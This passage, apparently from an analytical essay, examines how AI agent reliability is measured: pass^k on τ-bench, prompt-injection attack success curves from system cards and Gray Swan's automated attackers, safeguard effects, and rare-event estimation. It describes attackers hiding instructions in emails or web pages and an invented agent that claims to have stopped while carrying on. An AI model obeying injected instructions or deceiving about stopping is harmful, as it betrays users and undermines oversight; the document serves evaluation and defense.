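| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

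GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after the tasks were corrected. The original differences between models were small for a test with only 50 tasks. Inspect Evals reports a standard error of 7.1 points on it for a single run of GPT-5. But GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3 on the corrected tasks would be hard to explain by chance, and it did not appear on the original test.

Princeton University's agent leaderboard, HAL, gives results for all 50 airline tasks and for the 26 that Rabanser and colleagues kept. The highest accuracy is 58.8% in *τ-bench (airline, original)* and 83.1% in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Smaller sets have larger sampling errors, though, and each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost four percentage points of pass^k.

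A wrong answer key makes a task fail every time, so if 8% of the keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores 92% whether k is 1 or 8. Wrong keys also make tasks look more unequal in difficulty than they are, but they explain little of GPT-4o's retail result. If GPT-4o had been equally good at the 92% of tasks with correct keys, its pass^8 would still have been only about 3.5%, far below the actual figure.

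Ambiguous instructions do more damage as k grows. Yao and colleagues refined each task until they were certain it had only one possible outcome, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for problems. Cuadron and colleagues still judged that 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked detail. One told the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file, and the answer key accepted only one. If the customer picks a card at random, even a perfect agent passes a single trial half the time and eight trials in a row 0.4% of the time.

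Mistakes by the simulated customer have a similar effect. Barres and colleagues reviewed 50 retail conversations and found 6 in which the customer made an error that prevented success. If such errors occur independently in 12% of conversations, a perfect agent has a pass^1 of 88% and a pass^8 of 36%. How much this lowered the 2024 scores is unclear. Yao and colleagues attributed only 2% to 4% of the failed airline runs they sampled to the customer, but they used a different model to simulate the customer. In the banking domain, Shi and colleagues found critical customer errors in 4 of 194 conversations, which would limit a perfect agent's pass^4 to about 92%.

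### Whether agents need one success or k

Researchers disagree about whether pass@k or pass^k is the better measure for agents. Yao and colleagues consider pass@k suitable for programming, where automated tests can pick out a correct program from several attempts. They proposed pass^k for customer service because that work requires consistency, and point out that a real agent gets only one chance to serve a customer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends reporting both.

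One objection to pass^k is that customers rarely need the same thing done eight times. If a customer makes a request once, pass^1 is the probability that matters to them. The pass^k measure is more relevant to a company that gets the same request every day, or to a developer who wants to know whether an agent that passed a test will pass it again.

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends mainly on whether someone can recognize a failed attempt and undo it. A coding agent can work on a copy of the files and try again until the tests pass, so pass@k describes its usefulness fairly well. That no longer holds if its attempts can affect anything outside the copy. For example, a task counts as solved under pass@2 even if the agent deletes a customer's data on the first attempt and follows the policy only on the second.

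Cuadron and colleagues provide some evidence on which steps an agent can safely retry. They separated steps that change the database from steps that only look something up, and compared the number of each with the number in a correct solution. Each extra or missing change reduced the odds of success by between 55% and 96%, depending on the model and domain, while each extra or missing lookup reduced them by at most 19%. This difference is partly built into the test, because τ-bench scores the final state of the database and a lookup cannot alter it. The distinction is still useful, because an agent can repeat a search with little harm but may not be able to undo a refund or a cancellation. It therefore makes sense for testers to require consistent success on steps that can't be undone.

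An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency separately from success, so an agent that fails every time counts as consistent. On HAL's clean airline tasks, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for outcome consistency, while one with 65.4% accuracy scores only 0.31. Ranking by consistency alone would put the first agent higher, though it fails about twice as often. The pass^k measure avoids this problem because repeated failure doesn't raise the score.

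### What pass^k can miss

Pass^k is stricter than a mean compliance rate, but it is still an average over tasks. Model B, which always fails on 1% of prompts, therefore scores 99% for every k. That score is badly misleading if the prompts the model fails on include an order to stop.

Reporting the lowest-scoring task instead would introduce a different error. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of 115 tasks, and a tester runs each task eight times. There is a 99% chance that at least one task will show five or fewer successes by chance alone. The tester would have to rerun the lowest-scoring tasks to find out which are really worse than the others.

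Eight trials are also far too few to find rare failures. If an agent fails once in 10,000 trials on every task, its pass^8 is 99.92%, and it has a 91% chance of passing all 920 trials in eight runs of the 115 retail tasks. A perfect record on a single task doesn't prove much either, since eight successes in eight trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 31%.

Raising k far enough to expose such an agent is expensive, because its pass^k falls to 50% only when k is about 6,900. Barres and colleagues paid about $40 to run GPT-4.1 once on every task in their three domains, so 6,900 runs would cost about $276,000. Extrapolating from small values of k can't replace those runs. The early part of the curve mostly reflects tasks the agent often fails, but pass^k at large k depends on the tasks it seems to have mastered. A few trials of those tasks can't distinguish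 a failure probability of one in 100 from one in a million.

The ordinary versions of τ-bench have no attacker. The simulated customers can be impatient or mistaken, including about the policy, but they follow a script and do not search for wording that makes the agent break its rules. An attacker who does search needs the agent to fail only once in k attempts. The probability of at least one failure has the same form as pass@k, with the agent's failures counted as successes.

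## Attack success under a limited number of attempts

The adversarial worst case is the highest failure probability that an attacker can reach:

q* = max q(x), taken over every prompt x that the attacker could write.

There are far too many prompts to find q*, the worst-case failure rate, by trying them all. Testers instead rely on red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model and keep whatever works. This can only give a lower bound on q*. If a red team finds a prompt on which the model fails in 30% of runs, q* is at least 30%, give or take sampling error. If the team finds nothing, q* could still be 100%, since a prompt that nobody tried might work every time.

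Even the lower bound is valid only if the team reruns its best prompts. Among thousands of prompts tried once each, some will have worked mostly by luck or because the judge made a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 outputs, a perfect model that faces 200 attempts in each test scenario will appear to fail at least once in 18% of scenarios.

The bound can also be very loose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, gives an example. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 simulated coding tasks. An older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%, and the number of tasks with at least one success rose from 27 to 40. Opus 5 was the same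 in both tests, so the first result was a very poor guide to its worst case. The older version's results didn't rank the models reliably either, since it succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 (9.26%) than against Opus 5, while the newer version succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (56.87%).

### Why an unlimited attacker always wins

One objection to measuring the worst case is that an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed against practically any model, so the measurement doesn't distinguish between models. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. The probability of a whole output is the product of these probabilities, so harmful outputs also have a probability above zero, except for some outputs in products that discard the least likely tokens. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the probability of at least one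 success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows for any q above zero.

Security researchers make a similar claim about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows that instruction as though its user had given it. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that these attacks are impossible to prevent in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases. OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A reader replied under Schneier's post that the paper he relied on concerns a different kind of attack, and that models with another architecture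 might not have the weakness.

An attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed against any model that has a fixed chance of failing on each attempt, but real attackers have limits. A model that fails once in a trillion attempts is safe for practical purposes, because an attacker who makes one attempt per second would need about 22,000 years for an even chance of success. If the model fails once in 20 attempts, the same attacker would need only 14 seconds.

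To tell such models apart, testers have to specify the attacker:

- The budget is the number of attempts, k.
- Knowledge covers what the attacker has seen in advance, such as the user's task, the agent's tools or the model's replies to earlier attacks.
- The goal is the action that counts as a success, such as sending private files to a stranger.

They can then report a curve instead of a single number. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q in a given scenario, the attack success within k attempts is

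A(k) = average over scenarios of 1 − (1 − q)^k.

The success rate after one attempt is the relevant measure for an attack in an email that one agent reads once, while the rate after 100 attempts may be more relevant for an attacker who can keep probing the same product.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which Gray Swan measured how often attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Thousands of expert red-teamers had attacked leading models in Gray Swan's online arena, and the company selected attacks that had worked on several of them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% for Opus 4.5, and up to 92% for rival models. The article doesn't specify whether these figures come from the version of the test with only hidden instructions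 or the one that added direct attacks by the user, which succeeded more often.

If each attack on Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The figure for ten is fairly close to the published one, but the figure for 100 is far too high. As with pass^k, the gap arises because the chance of success varies between scenarios. If attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working in the others, the success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what The Decoder reports.

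Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them include a group of highly resistant scenarios. If an attack has at least a 2% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts will all fail at most 13% of the time. For all 100 to fail in 37% of cases overall, the chance of success per attempt must be below 2% in at least 27% of scenarios.

Because A(k) is an average over scenarios, it understates the risk from an attacker who can choose which kind of task to target and will avoid the resistant ones. In the example above, an attacker who made 100 attempts at any one of the vulnerable scenarios would have a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

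### Repeated and different attacks

The calculation assumes that an attacker picks an attack at random before each attempt, rather than repeating the same one. Suppose half the attacks in a pool always work in a given scenario and the other half never do. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it succeeds half the time, no matter how many attempts they make. An attacker who picks again at random before each attempt has a 99.9% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

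The attack success rate may level off as attempts increase because some scenarios are resistant, or because the attacker is repeating ineffective attacks. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 says that the attacks came from a pool, but not whether all the attempts in a scenario were different. Some of the 37% of cases that survived 100 attempts may therefore be due to weak attacks rather than resistant scenarios.

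Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 went through 7,124 runs with 1,804 attacks on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, or about four runs per attack, so the published figure for 15 attempts can't come from running each attack 15 times. The benchmark has 37 scenarios, with an average of 49 attacks and 193 runs each. Gray Swan probably calculated success rates for different numbers of attempts by combining runs of different attacks on the same scenario.

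### Results for newer models

Results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, varied widely by task. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the agent was writing code. In computer use, where an agent operates a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in the computer-use test in Anthropic's later system cards. With 14 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval around 78.6% runs from 49% to 95%.

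Opus 4.5 had resisted every computer-use attack when it used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Anthropic responded by promising to develop stronger attacks, so some or all of Opus 4.6's worse result may come from a stronger attacker rather than a less resistant model.

By mid-2026, Anthropic had also retired the benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 curve, because recent Claude models scored at or near the maximum. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, comes from Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. All its attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as destroying data or making unwanted payments. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 uses a version from early 2026 with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the card for Fable 5.1 uses a larger version with 1,804 attacks.

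| Model | Test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% (100) |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | – | 78.6% (200) |
| Opus 4.8 | IPI, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | – | 5.5% (15) |
| Opus 5 | IPI, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | – | 2.0% (15) |
| Opus 5 | IPI, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15) |
| Fable 5.1 | IPI, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15) |

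Only rows from the same test are comparable. The rate fell from 63.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5, but the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts all changed too, so the risk didn't necessarily fall thirtyfold. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts more than doubled from one version of the IPI benchmark to the next, although Anthropic hadn't released a new version of the model.

Part of that increase may come from a filter that was active only in the later test. It detects requests related to cybersecurity or biology and can pass them to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. On the IPI benchmark, the filter made no clear difference to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that an older model took over and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Fable 5.1's very low score is based on only these five successes, so its relative standard error is about 45%.

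The filter had a much larger effect on the coding tasks. With the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and the attacks in those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 handled the other 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The requests that the filter let through may have contained weaker attacks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, a safeguard against one kind of misuse seems to have made the product more vulnerable to another.

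Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests without the usual safeguards, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A malicious request from the user and an instruction hidden in an email are different routes of attack, so a model can become more resistant to one and less resistant to the other.

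Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, is the newest in the family. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in computer use. Fable 5.1 is also weakest in computer use, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

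### Successful attempts and broken scenarios

Instead of a full curve, Anthropic now often reports the share of all attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Comparing the two shows how concentrated the failures are.

Anthropic's July card reports a test of Opus 5 on 129 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attack attempts per scenario and no safeguards. With extended thinking, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally hard, we would expect at least one success in about 40 of them. Attacks succeeded in only 11, where about 43% of attempts worked. Opus 5 therefore resembles model B, which fails repeatedly on a few prompts and never on the rest.

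A safeguard can also affect the two numbers very differently. Anthropic's products use probes, which scan incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. Against the newer version of Shade, probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. But with 200 attempts, Shade still succeeded at least once on all 40 coding tasks, the same as without probes.

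For browsing, Anthropic adds a second layer of defense that blocks dangerous actions before the agent can carry them out. With both layers on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, and that bound applies only to attackers no better than those in the test. The result therefore gives limited support to The Decoder's headline, which suggests that the problem may be solved for browsers.

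### Fixed and adaptive attackers

The IPI benchmark consists of fixed attacks, which red-teamers wrote in advance against other models. Every model faces the same set, so testers can easily compare models and repeat the comparisons. However, a model may resist these attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic warns in its system cards that fixed sets can create a false sense of security.

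An adaptive attacker changes its attack in response to what the model does. Shade does this during training, but Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest ones. Anthropic's September browsing test has a similar limitation, because its attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused on later models.

Attacks developed against an older model may make newer models look more robust than they are. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for the IPI benchmark, where the models that red-teamers targeted in the original competitions tend to do worse because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its latest comparison. The September browsing test used attacks developed against Opus 4.7, so the low success rate on Opus 5 (2.09% without safeguards) may partly reflect how much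 the two models differ.

Letting people attack the new model itself avoids this problem. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic did this for Opus 4.8 in a one-week bounty programme with outside red-teamers. The company was still setting up a similar programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

Anthropic considers its adaptive tests too harsh in another respect. Shade trains on the scenarios it is later tested on and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually know much less about their target, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. These are good reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast for real attacks. But the point about detection is weaker for prompt injection, because an attacker can send one email to 1,000 people, each of whom sees it only once. If 0.2% of attempts succeed, about two of those people's agents would follow the hidden instruction.

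Extending a curve beyond its last published point is also unreliable when the attacker learns from failures. The attack success rate against Opus 5 on the first IPI version was 2.0% within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the rate within 100 would be between 2.0% and about 13%. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed on the next attempt, so the rate could exceed 13%.

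### What developers publish

VentureBeat compared four AI developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score of 0.963, based on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google claimed increased resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no number. Meta gave a result for its guardrail software rather than for a model, reporting that the software cut the success rate on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%.

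TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes test results that OpenAI published in August. The tests used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for making other models break higher-priority instructions. Its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts on Sol. On the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, the averages were 3.32% and 2.94%.

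The average success rate per attempt puts only loose limits on the success rate over many attempts. The chance that Sol fails at least once in 100 independent attempts could be as low as 3.77%, if the same few scenarios fail every time, or as high as 98%, if all scenarios are equally hard. On the first IPI version, attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, about half the 38% expected if all scenarios were equally hard.

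The IPI results also put OpenAI's models in the opposite order. In OpenAI's own test, Luna had the lowest average attack success rate and Sol the highest. On the IPI benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The two tests use different attacks and allow different numbers of attempts, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which difference reversed the order.

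## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe

By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion runs without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a billion runs. With rare-event estimation, they can use far fewer runs, because they make failures artificially common and then correct the estimate for this.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

As with models A and B, rare failures can be spread evenly over all prompts or confined to a few, and the two cases need different measurements.

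For rare outputs, the tester fixes a prompt x and estimates q(x), so the only randomness is in how the model generates text. For rare prompts, the tester fixes a distribution of prompts and estimates q̄, the mean of q(x) over that distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the second problem. In that study, the model always outputs its most likely next token (the fragment of text that a model writes in one step), so q(x) is either 0 or 1 and q̄ is the share of prompts that trigger the failure.

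Neither q(x) nor q̄ can replace the other. A tiny q(x) on one prompt offers little reassurance if a harmless rewording can raise it by several orders of magnitude, as Angell and colleagues found. The same is true of a tiny q̄ if users send a different mix of prompts from the one used to estimate it.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a tester wants to know how often an agent disobeys one particular order to stop. Importance sampling has four steps:

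1. Choose another source of outputs in which disobedience is common. Statisticians call this source the proposal.
2. Draw n outputs from the proposal and have a judge mark the failures.
3. Give each failing output y the weight P(y)/S(y), where P(y) is the agent's probability of producing y and S(y) is the proposal's.
4. Add up the weights of the failing outputs and divide by n.

An output that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the agent does therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. To see why this gives the right answer on average, let h(y) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

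q = Σ P(y) · h(y) = Σ S(y) · [P(y)/S(y)] · h(y).

The left-hand sum is the agent's failure probability. The right-hand sum is the average weight per output when the outputs come from the proposal. S(y) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every failing output the agent can.

In the invented example below, the agent disobeys in 0.01% of runs, either by refusing openly or by claiming to have stopped while carrying on.

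| Output | Agent | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to stop | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Claims to have stopped but carries on | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.8 |
| Stops | 99.99% | 50% | – | 49.99% | – |

With the good proposal, about 500 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and each has a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.01%, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need ten million runs to be as precise.

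This proposal works well because it produces the two kinds of failure in the same ratio as the agent does, so all the weights are equal. A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the agent does. Every weight would then equal q, and one sample would be enough. But the tester would have to know q already to build this proposal.

The poor proposal also fails half the time, but it almost never produces the false claim, which is the agent's more common failure. In about 90% of tests with 1,000 samples, no false claim appears and the estimate is 0.002%, five times too low. If one does appear, its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to 0.082%, about eight times too high. The estimates still average 0.01% over many tests, but a single test is nearly useless. A tester who sees no false claims also gets no warning, because the relative standard error they calculate is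 about 3%, the same as with the good proposal.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and warns that it can occur even when the proposal produces many failures. Long answers make it worse, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the agent is 5% more likely than the proposal to write each token of a 200-token answer, the answer's weight is about 17,000.

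One precaution, used in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution. If a tenth of the samples come from there, no weight can exceed 10. This wouldn't help with the poor proposal above, whose largest weight is only 0.8, because its problem is that the important failure hardly ever turns up in the samples.

### Harmful answers to a fixed request

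Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests described earlier. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer under ordinary sampling, for all five models they tested.

| Model | Most likely answer only | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
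| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it answered more.

A count like this is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfect model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. However, if the judge makes such mistakes equally often for every model, Olmo-3-7B's low result implies that the judge's false-flag rate can't be much above two in 100,000, so false flags can't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

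Sampling this heavily takes more than three million answers per model. To reduce the number, the researchers used importance sampling, in which they sampled from a deliberately less safe version of each model and weighted the answers. With 1,000 weighted answers per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. For these estimates, 500 weighted answers were enough, so importance sampling reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20. It helped most where the failures were rarest.

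These comparisons cover only failures that 10,000 ordinary samples can detect. They exclude requests on which ordinary sampling found no failure, which were 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Ordinary sampling is also a poor standard for failures it can barely detect. If the true failure probability is one in 100,000, then 10,000 samples will contain no failure about 90% of the time, and otherwise the estimate will be at least ten times too high.

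Some published estimates are far lower still. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer is about one in 200 billion, too low to confirm with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling. The rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers after fewer ordinary samples, which supports the estimates at the upper end of the range but not those at the lower end.

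The technique also requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that define it, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a related technique to estimate how often a model shows a harmless behaviour, writing text that is hard to read. They had TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, continue one opening sentence about a rhinoceros, and scored each result with a standard readability formula. They sampled from a distribution that multiplies the model's own probability for a text by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with the score. They varied how steeply this factor changes with the score, combined the samples and reweighted them.

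The researchers could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than they could with 4.2 million ordinary samples, while generating about the same amount of text. But some estimates for the rarest outcomes changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the sampling runs, so they regard these estimates as probably correct only to within an order of magnitude. Many of the least readable samples repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave these repetitive texts a surprisingly high probability.

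This approach works well for readability because nearly every text has a slightly different score. A judge that gives almost every output a zero doesn't provide these small differences. Dorman and colleagues recommend replacing such a measure with a smoother one that correlates with it.

### Failures that cluster on a few prompts

Importance sampling works for prompts too. Testers sample from a new distribution that favors prompts on which the model often fails, and weight each prompt by its probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the new one.

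Kim and colleagues did this with school maths problems. They used templates with variable names and numbers, and about 100,000 versions of each template. To filter out chance errors, they took several answers to each problem and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong.

The remaining failures were heavily concentrated. On one template, about 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of the failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when a recipe's sugar-to-water ratio ended in 1, because the model needlessly converted cups to teaspoons. Both models therefore resemble model B, which always fails on a few prompts.

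The researchers first sampled all versions of a problem equally, then used the cross-entropy method to repeatedly raise the probability of the names and numbers that had appeared in failures. In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, they needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. The reduction was usually smaller when failures were less concentrated. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another template, it was 3.7-fold with a vote of four answers and 16.4-fold with a vote of 16.

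On that last template, with a vote of 16, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 0.0614% of problems and gpt-oss-20b on 0.0254%. Both models are more than 99.9% accurate, so an ordinary benchmark would probably show them as equal, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails 2.4 times as often.

This method uses observed failures to adjust the sampling distribution, so a round of sampling that produces none leaves the distribution unchanged and gives the tester no advantage over ordinary sampling. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure reliably. The "five nines" in their title means a failure rate of 0.001%, but the rates they report are mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%. The method also adjusts each name and number separately, so it should help less when a failure depends on a particular combination of them.

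### Multilevel splitting

If failures are too rare to find directly, testers can approach them in stages. For this they need a score that shows how close each run came to failing. They set a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K, where a score of L_K or more is a failure. The failure probability is then a product of conditional probabilities:

q̄ = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1)).

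If there are six factors of one tenth each, the product is one in a million, but each factor is large enough to measure with 1,000 samples. The procedure for rare prompts is:

1. Run the model on 1,000 random prompts and score the results.
2. Set L₁ so that the highest-scoring 100 prompts reach it, and discard the others.
3. Make 900 new prompts through small random changes to those 100, rejecting any change that takes the score below L₁. The changes must preserve the original distribution above the threshold.
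4. Set L₂ in the same way and continue until the threshold reaches the level of a failure, then multiply the factors.

Six stages take 5,500 runs. If the samples within each stage were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million runs to reach the same error. The real error is larger, because many of the prompts in a stage descend from the same few ancestors and resemble each other.

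Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting in their RareTrap framework. RareTrap requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers, so it also works on commercial models. Because splitting needs prompts that can change in small steps, they convert random numbers into short strings of text using a second model's vocabulary. The prompts therefore come from an artificial distribution rather than a sample of real requests.

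The failure measured was an output of more than 20,000 tokens. On a shared set of prompts, the estimated failure rates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. GPT-5.4 exceeded the limit on 1.3% of prompts at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 0.034% at its high setting. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about one failure in the 3,700 runs used for the Claude estimate.

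The two commercial results aren't directly comparable because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude, and a blocked prompt can't lead to a long answer. Among the prompts that got through, the failure rate would be about 0.12%, still roughly a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

The choice of prompts had an even larger effect. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 exceeded the limit on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not estimate how common a behaviour is in real use. They checked four of their estimates against ordinary sampling and found good agreement, but make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures. Many of the failures were not rare, and in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, 200 ordinary samples were enough.

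Output length suits splitting because a 10,000-token answer is clearly closer to the limit than a 500-token one. It's harder to define what counts as coming close to ignoring an order to stop. An agent's score might stay at zero until it disobeys, in which case the intermediate thresholds wouldn't help.

### Splitting unfinished answers

For a fixed prompt, a tester can look for early signs of failure in an unfinished answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals and use its internal activations (the numbers it computes while generating text) to group partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then continue more copies of the answers in rare, risky-looking groups and fewer of those in common groups, adjusting each answer's weight in the estimate to compensate.

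Suppose 100 partial answers each start with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look risky. The tester makes 50 copies from those two, each with a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. The tester also cuts the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196. If five of the risky copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

All the text comes from the original model, so the tester doesn't need to build a proposal. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers. Poor grouping does make the estimate less precise. In the example, a single failure among the answers that looked safe would add almost two percentage points to it.

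### Estimates without an observed failure

Every method so far gives an estimate of zero unless it produces at least one failure. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ask whether testers could estimate the probability of failure without observing one. To show why this might be possible, they give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but if we treat the function as random, we can easily estimate the probability of that output at about one in 2^256.

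Wu and Hilton ran their experiments on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, in which each token is drawn independently. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured using 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples.

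Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once. Two methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that made the target token more likely. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs.

The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so n real samples give n² artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. With 65,000 samples, that makes more than four billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee this.

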